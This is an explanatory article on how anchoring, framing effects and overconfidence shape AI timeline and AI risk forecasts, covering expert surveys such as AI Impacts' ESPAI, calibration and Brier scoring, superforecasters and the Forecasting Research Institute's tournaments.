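# Heuristics and biases in AI forecasting: framing effects, overconfidence and calibration

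## Anchoring, framing, overconfidence and calibration: what the terms mean

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to cause some kind of harm. Forecasters use trend lines and models, but nearly all their estimates depend at some point on a person's judgment about which trend to extend, what counts as "human-level", or what number to write down. Psychologists have studied such judgments closely since around 1970. They found that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that mostly work well but also produce biases, which are errors that recur predictably. Anchoring, framing effects and overconfidence are the biases that matter most to people who collect AI forecasts or act on them.

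### What a timeline forecast states

Someone who predicts "human-level AI by 2040" hasn't said how likely they think it is. They might be nearly certain, or they might give it a 50% chance. A complete forecast gives the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by 2030, by 2031, and so on for every year. These probabilities form a curve called a timeline distribution, which can rise or stay level but never fall.

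Surveys usually collect three points on such a curve, because hardly anyone will fill it in year by year. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the first survey in a series from the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. In the fixed-years framing, others saw three horizons (10, 25 and 50 years) and gave a probability for each. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45 years. Everything between and beyond a respondent's three points, including the smoothness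 of the line on a chart, comes from the fitting formula.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to move toward a number the person has already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 from the wheel, and 45% among people who got a 65. The subjects had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore the number. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

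People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and adjusted upward, and both groups stopped far too early. A forecaster who starts from their own first guess may therefore be no less prone to anchoring than one who has just read a headline with a year in it.

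Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people misjudge the probability of chains of events. In one experiment, most subjects preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. They seem to have started at 90% and adjusted down too little. Anchoring therefore leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan with many necessary steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that a system will fail when the failure of any one part is enough. Arguments about AI can involve either kind of estimate, such as the chance that several necessary breakthroughs all happen or that at least one of several possible failures does.

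### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused only by the wording or format of the question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 students read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same options described as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. University faculty and physicians showed the same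 reversal.

That experiment measured preferences, not estimates. A less famous test in the 1974 article is much closer to forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman took 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group of people for a value that the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below (or, for some items, above). They showed the median answers to a separate group and asked for the odds that the truth was above (or below) each one. If format made no difference, the second group's answer should have been 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

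Neither format produced good probabilities. The people naming values were overconfident, since events they had put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The people stating odds were too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings in the AI surveys are the same two formats, with dates instead of distances.

### Overconfidence

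Overconfidence here means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges too narrow, for the forecaster's actual hit rate. In the standard experiment, from 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students, most of them at the business school, about quantities they did not know, such as how many of their fellow students preferred bourbon to Scotch. Some of the students gave a range for each quantity, with a 1% chance that the truth was below it and a 1% chance that the truth was above it. The truth should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time, according to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review of the literature by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. When other students were asked for "astonishingly" low and high values, 38% of the answers still fell outside their ranges.

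Alpert and Raiffa then tried training other groups. After ten questions, they gave participants a full report of their results and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. In two of these groups, the misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the proper rate.

Two later studies in the same review also had discouraging results. Hession and McCarthy urged their subjects to check that the middle part of each range held half of the probability, and most of those who checked made the range narrower. Brown gave people years of historical data with each question, but the true value still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of his 14 questions, copying the historical minimum and maximum would have produced no misses.

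Tversky and Kahneman attribute the narrow ranges partly to anchoring. People start with a best guess, move up a little for the top of the range and down a little for the bottom, and stop too soon both times. Anchoring probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite data from Pitz, whose subjects were overconfident even when he supplied the value and asked only for a probability. If they had anchored on even odds, they should have been too cautious.

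Weather forecasters are the encouraging exception. In two studies, they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. Weather forecasters state probabilities as part of their job and learn the outcome a day later. But a different group of them, some of whose forecasts covered several days, did badly. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI don't get anything close to daily feedback.

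Gelman (2025), in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, explains that widening every range is harder than it sounds, because somebody who knows that ranges tend to be too narrow may have widened theirs already. He suggests writing down the naive range first and then stretching it by about 1.5. If the errors follow a normal curve, that is roughly enough to turn a range that contains the true value a third of the time into one that contains it half the time. He tried this on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, and his naive range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards became 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which the naive range already contained. One case proves nothing either way, but stretching a range does make it less precise.

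### Too narrow, or leaning one way

It is easy to confuse overconfidence with a quite different fault, that of estimates which all lean in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for the dates of ten AI milestones, and five of the dates fall outside. If some came before the range opened and some after it closed, the ranges were too narrow and wider ones would have helped. If AI reached all five milestones before the range opened, the forecaster was expecting progress too late, and the better cure is to move the ranges earlier. (There is a complication. One surprise about the general pace of AI can shift every milestone at once, so five misses on the same side may amount to a single mistake.)

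Excessive certainty and a lean toward one answer can be measured separately. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. The researchers fitted a curve to these judgments, with one number for extremity and another for lean. On extremity, where 1 is perfect and lower numbers mean excessive certainty, the novices started at around 0.28. On lean, where 0 is perfect, they started at about 0.1, so they barely favored either answer but were much too sure. Some of them then practiced alongside an AI model that displayed cautious probabilities. Their extremity figure rose to 0.55, which means they judged their own uncertainty better, but they showed no clear advantage over the other participants in telling the cells apart.

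### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one. If it rains after a forecast of 30%, 30% may still have been the right probability, so checking a forecaster requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities they use.

The Brier score measures the error in a set of forecasts, so lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

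Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% each time scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. One who said 90% each time scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between 90% and 70%. A forecaster who said 50% each time would also score 0.25, because 50% is equally far from 70%. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster was too confident or not confident enough.

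The forecaster who said 70% each time is perfectly calibrated and no help at all to a person who wants to know *which* seven events will happen. Always stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, has this effect. Compare a forecaster who gives 100% to five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. This forecaster is calibrated too, but scores 0.12. Lichtenstein and colleagues give a formula, due to Murphy, that separates the two virtues:

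$$B=\bar c(1-\bar c)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(r_t-c_t)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(c_t-\bar c)^2$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of forecasts that share the stated probability $r_t$, $c_t$ is the fraction of those events that happened, and $\bar c$ is the fraction of all $N$ events that happened. The first term depends only on the events (0.21 in the example). The middle term is the calibration error. The last term, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated more likely events from less likely ones, and lowers the score. For the forecaster who used 100% and 40%, the sum is 0.21 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.12.

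Measuring calibration takes a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when 35% would be right, and 80% when 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that this person looks perfectly calibrated can be as high as one half. AI forecasting has far fewer than 100 resolved questions about its large milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

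### Early applications to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, discussed this research in a 2008 essay on biases in judging global risks, and retells the wheel-of-fortune study for general readers in *Anchoring and Adjustment*. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied actual predictions, starting from a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range, or the year given a 50% chance if there was one.

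The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Predictions clustered mildly at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions labeled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labeled "non-expert". Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which contradicts a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. The most widely repeated conclusion was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

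That conclusion rests on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for experts and non-experts. What the paper had used as one was apparently a column recording whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Both original authors agreed that it was a mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures by type of predictor:

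| Predictor | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the difference doesn't show that either group is more accurate. Sotala (2016), in his own post on the error, argues that the broader case against expert timelines still holds, because experts contradict one another, many of their past predictions failed, and the task provides almost none of the feedback people need to build expertise.

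That seems right, but the data can't show much more. Reducing each prediction to one year discards anything the predictor said about uncertainty, so the 95 dates can't show whether anyone was calibrated. The 15 predictions that had already failed were all too early, but that was the only way a dated prediction could have failed by 2012, because one can be shown to be too late only once human-level AI exists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two other reasons to suspect that public predictions of this sort lean early: optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Its overall guess is that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative".

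## Wording the question: how the format moves the answer

The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database came from people who chose to make them in public. Surveys avoid this self-selection because the organizers pick whom to ask. But the organizers also choose the wording, which can shift answers about AI timelines by decades.

### One question, two timelines

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the most recent round, from 2024. The largest was in 2023, when 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they randomly assigned each participant to the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities framing, and kept to it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. They did the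 curve-fitting and averaging as in 2016, using a gamma curve (a standard rising curve with two adjustable numbers).

Random assignment makes the comparison informative. The two groups differ only by chance, so any large difference between their answers comes from the format. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the 2023 answers before any curve-fitting. These are the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people:

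| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: probability at each horizon |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

Researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for its probability by a given year gave it a 50% chance within 40. The averaged curves also differ by a factor of two, reaching 50% at 17 and 34 years. The published forecast of 24 years, or 2047, combines both groups' answers.

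That gap is larger than most of the changes in opinion that people use these surveys to detect. The combined HLMI forecast moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. An organizer who had switched formats between rounds could easily have created or hidden a shift of that size. (The 2023 shift does look real. As Grace and colleagues note, even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.)

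The effect also appears in narrower questions than those about human-level AI. In Adamczewski's analysis of forecasts about automating retail sales jobs, the median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

The effect also appeared before 2023. Grace and colleagues saw framing effects in every prediction question of the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies before it. In their regression, the fixed-probabilities format made HLMI timelines about 29% shorter (p = 0.044). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a larger effect among 289 researchers surveyed in 2019. They report timelines 57% shorter, but this seems to be a mistake. Their coefficient is −0.570 on the logarithm of years, and $e^{-0.57}$ is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57%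 *as long*, or 43% shorter. They also ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of variables they tested. This is not a good reason to doubt the effect, because its direction has been the same in survey after survey, but its size is uncertain.

The same paper has a more awkward result. Zhang and colleagues also went back to 49 people from the 2016 survey and gave each of them the same format as before. The 27 in the fixed-probabilities group had barely moved: their median for even odds went from 47 years to 40, and a test across all three points found no significant change (p = 0.86). The 22 in the fixed-years group had become more skeptical, and their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10% (p = 0.03). With so few people this could be chance. Still, anyone asking whether researchers had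 changed their minds would have got a different answer from each format. (The 2016 paper gives the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked on both surveys, give 10, 20 and 40 for the HLMI question.)

### Why the formats disagree

Grace and colleagues call the two formats logically equivalent and know of no clear evidence about which is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. The explanations below are therefore conjectures, although the published numbers are evidence against some of them.

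One possible explanation is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found in their test with air distances, where people who named values were overconfident and people who stated odds were too cautious, giving probabilities too close to 50%. A straight line through the fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI gives roughly 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40 years. Caution in the fixed-years group should therefore have raised the first number and lowered the second. The fixed-years medians were 10% and 50%, so caution could explain the lower 40-year answer but not the lower 10-year one.

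Anchoring on the years in the question is another possible explanation. The simplest version fails, because a respondent who took 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the plausible range would presumably put even odds near 20 years. Some accidental evidence supports a subtler version. For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 survey offered horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, while Zhang and colleagues offered 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier in 2019, even though the new wording required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly, which is harder than its being feasible. Meanwhile, the returning fixed-probabilities respondents, who saw no years in either survey, gave later dates (p = 0.041). Closer horizons could have produced this contrast, but the stricter wording could also explain the later dates, and recent progress in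 language models could explain the earlier ones.

A third possibility is that the fixed-probabilities format assumes the milestone will eventually become 90% likely, which leaves people who doubt this with no natural answer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used this format at three AI conferences, and 15 of their 164 respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. Some explained in the comments that they meant "never". Other doubters may go along with the question and name a year, whereas in the fixed-years format they can write 0%. This would lower the fixed-years probabilities at every horizon, which is what the HLMI medians show. This explanation fits the medians better than the other two, but the fit is weak evidence because the explanation was proposed after the pattern was known.

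### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the milestone has an even larger effect. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Yet an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but the questions differ in other ways too. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That assumption can't account for much of the gap by itself. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the averaged FAOL curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051. To lower a 50% chance without disruption to less than 20% overall, respondents would have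 to think a major disruption to science is more than 60% likely by mid-century.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. That late date might have anchored their FAOL answer. Or thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of real obstacles, in which case the later answer is the better-considered one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, add two possibilities from their question testing: people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may answer about when employers will adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility.

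Forecasts ought to differ when the questions describe different events, and such differences are not framing effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and when it would be able to do 99%. The median dates for a 50% chance were 25 and 50 years away. A summary that calls both events "human-level AI" hides the difference between them.

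### From the answers to a headline

By the time a survey result reaches a newspaper, the analysts have made several more choices. Adamczewski reran the 2023 data to see which of them matter:

| Curve | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

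(The published paper has 2116, not 2110, for FAOL.)

The overall result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that matched every answer exactly. A gamma curve often can't pass through all three of a person's points, and in one bad case it turned a 90% probability into 99.98%.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. If most respondents give FAOL almost no chance by some early year and a few think it nearly certain, the few pull up the mean while the median stays near zero. In later years, most respondents think FAOL likely, but a minority near zero holds the mean down, which is why the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median gives a steeper curve, which looks more confident even though the answers are the same. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

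He argues that analysts should merge HLMI and FAOL into one sensible number because readers will remember only one. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a figure for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave HLMI alone and one gave both. The sample is small, but the organizers had also conceded, in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), that their own headline "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

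The merged date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date, but it isn't obviously more correct. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally, and a different weighting would give a different year. He argues, reasonably, that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so its authors can't object to merging on principle. But that could also be a reason to avoid both merges.

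### Questions about extinction

Small changes of wording have had modest effects on estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The specified cause was future AI advances in one question, human inability to control advanced AI in another, and AI advances within the next 100 years in the third. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 10% for the question about loss of control and 5% for the other two. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than that for AI advances overall. However, different people answered each version, and 5% and 10% are neighboring round numbers. Across the survey's extinction-related questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10%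 ranged from 38% to 51%.

Changing the form of the answer has had a far larger effect. Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about the risk of extinction caused by AI. People who answered in percent gave a median of 2%. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

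The second group saw the examples and also used a different answer format. The lightning figure may have worked as an anchor, or a percentage box may lead people to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Separating these two effects would take four groups, with and without examples in each format.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responds to this concern about her survey in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents gave much higher numbers, which can't all be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and she points out that even if others replicated it, the odds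 format might not be the more reliable one.

The rounding argument works well against rounding but less well against anchoring, because a person with no settled estimate has nothing to round and may take their number from the question. The effect may be smaller among AI researchers, who are presumably more comfortable with probabilities than the general public, but a comparison using experts would be much better evidence than that assumption.

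### The LEAP scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem in 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and others. Panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments.

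A critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress. The critic argued that the lowest option should have been close to stagnation, because respondents infer from the options what range the survey's designers consider normal, and this anchors their answers. Panelists only had to pick the best *match*, so one who expected stagnation could still choose "slow", but the options may still have anchored the panel. Researchers could test this by giving half the panel a fourth, lower scenario and seeing whether the share for "rapid" falls.

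The critic's other complaint, about reporting, was plainly right. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) records that the Institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But panelists had estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030. The Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

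The two statements can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose "moderate" thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will come first. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. This expert also expects an average share of 23%, but thinks there is a 23% chance that "rapid" will come first.

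### What a question writer can do

Someone writing a timeline question can follow AI Impacts and give each format to a random half of the respondents. This shows how much the format changes the answers, but it halves the sample behind each curve. It also leaves two answers and no known way to choose between them. Publishing both is more honest than publishing only the average, since nothing suggests that the truth lies halfway.

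Another option is to give everyone both formats and ask them to resolve any conflict. This makes the survey longer, and the first answer will probably influence the second, but respondents get to see their own inconsistency, which they never do in ESPAI. A preliminary question about whether the milestone will *ever* happen would help respondents who doubt that it will. Analysts would then need a curve that can level off below 100%, which a gamma curve can't do.

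Anyone repeating a survey has a strong reason to keep the same wording, time horizons and question order, even if they no longer like them. If a question is bad enough to replace, running the old and new versions together for one round preserves the trend but requires more respondents.

No format for asking about very small risks is neutral. Percentages encourage people to answer in whole numbers, and examples give them anchors. A simple precaution is to show people their answer in the other form ("2% is 1 in 50") and let them revise it, although this might replace one influence with another. With scenarios, asking directly for probabilities avoids LEAP's reporting problem, but then someone has to decide in 2030 which scenario came true. A panel vote settles that, but it produces a number that readers will mistake for a probability.

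Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve and the spread of opinion, instead of a single year such as 2047. For the merged 2023 data, that means a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with the middle half of respondents giving anything from 1% to 60% for the earlier date.

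## Choosing the forecasters: experts, superforecasters and tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting evidence that subject knowledge improves political forecasts surprisingly little. He then helped to find people who forecast better.

### Tetlock's experts

Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did no better overall than giving each outcome one chance in three, and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and around a quarter of those they called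 certain did not.

Specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields who answered the same questions. How people thought mattered more. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The worst forecasts were long-range predictions that people with one big theory made in their own specialty, which is a concern for anyone collecting AI timelines from specialists.

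### What the Good Judgment Project added

In 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament in which five university-based groups answered the same questions under the same scoring rule. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe how their group, the Good Judgment Project, won by training forecasters, putting them in teams, selecting the best and combining their answers with better formulas.

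The group built experiments into its entry, so we can see what most of these steps contributed. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average existing estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

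These are the average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so scores range from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
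| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last week. Training had a smaller effect, and people already in teams gained little from it that year. Still, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that a training module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years.

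If the top 2% of forecasters had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they didn't, two years in a row. Working in elite teams may have helped, however. The experiment had no comparison group of top performers working alone, so it can't separate their skill from the benefit of having 11 excellent colleagues.

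Combining forecasts also helped, by more than averaging alone would have. If several people each say 70% for different good reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would probably go higher, so the project's formulas pushed the average away from 50%.

The forecasters were well calibrated too. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017) examined three years of the tournament, with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point among trained forecasters in teams. As news came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. The forecasters were far better calibrated than the Harvard students were with their 98% ranges, although giving a probability for a stated event is easier than giving a range.

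All this evidence comes from questions very unlike those about advanced AI. Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Forecasters could look up how long such governments usually last and revise their answers as news arrived, and the table shows how much those late revisions helped. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. They also cite a later study by Tetlock in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple base rates on some questions, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

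### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about human extinction by 2100, which is well outside that range. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some accounts swap these figures, including the summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The experts came from several fields and only about 30 were AI experts, so the AI experts' medians are much less reliable than one might expect from the total of 169.

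Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. They also explained their reasoning, and their teammates voted on which explanations were most useful, with cash prizes for the winners.

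Rewarding accuracy was harder because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay a bonus. For years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and the closest predictions scored best. People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. That might mean that better forecasters are less worried, but it might also be a product of the method. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

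These were the final median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
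| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said that the private first-stage medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. After four months of debate, the difference had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median fell slightly. Karger is wary of crediting this to persuasion, because growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts.

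The debates were uneven. In one exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one person pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Several former participants complained about slow written discussions with mostly anonymous teammates.

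### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran another study, with fewer participants and more contact between them. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

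The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. (Because the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, 20% and 0.12% don't represent experts and superforecasters in general.)

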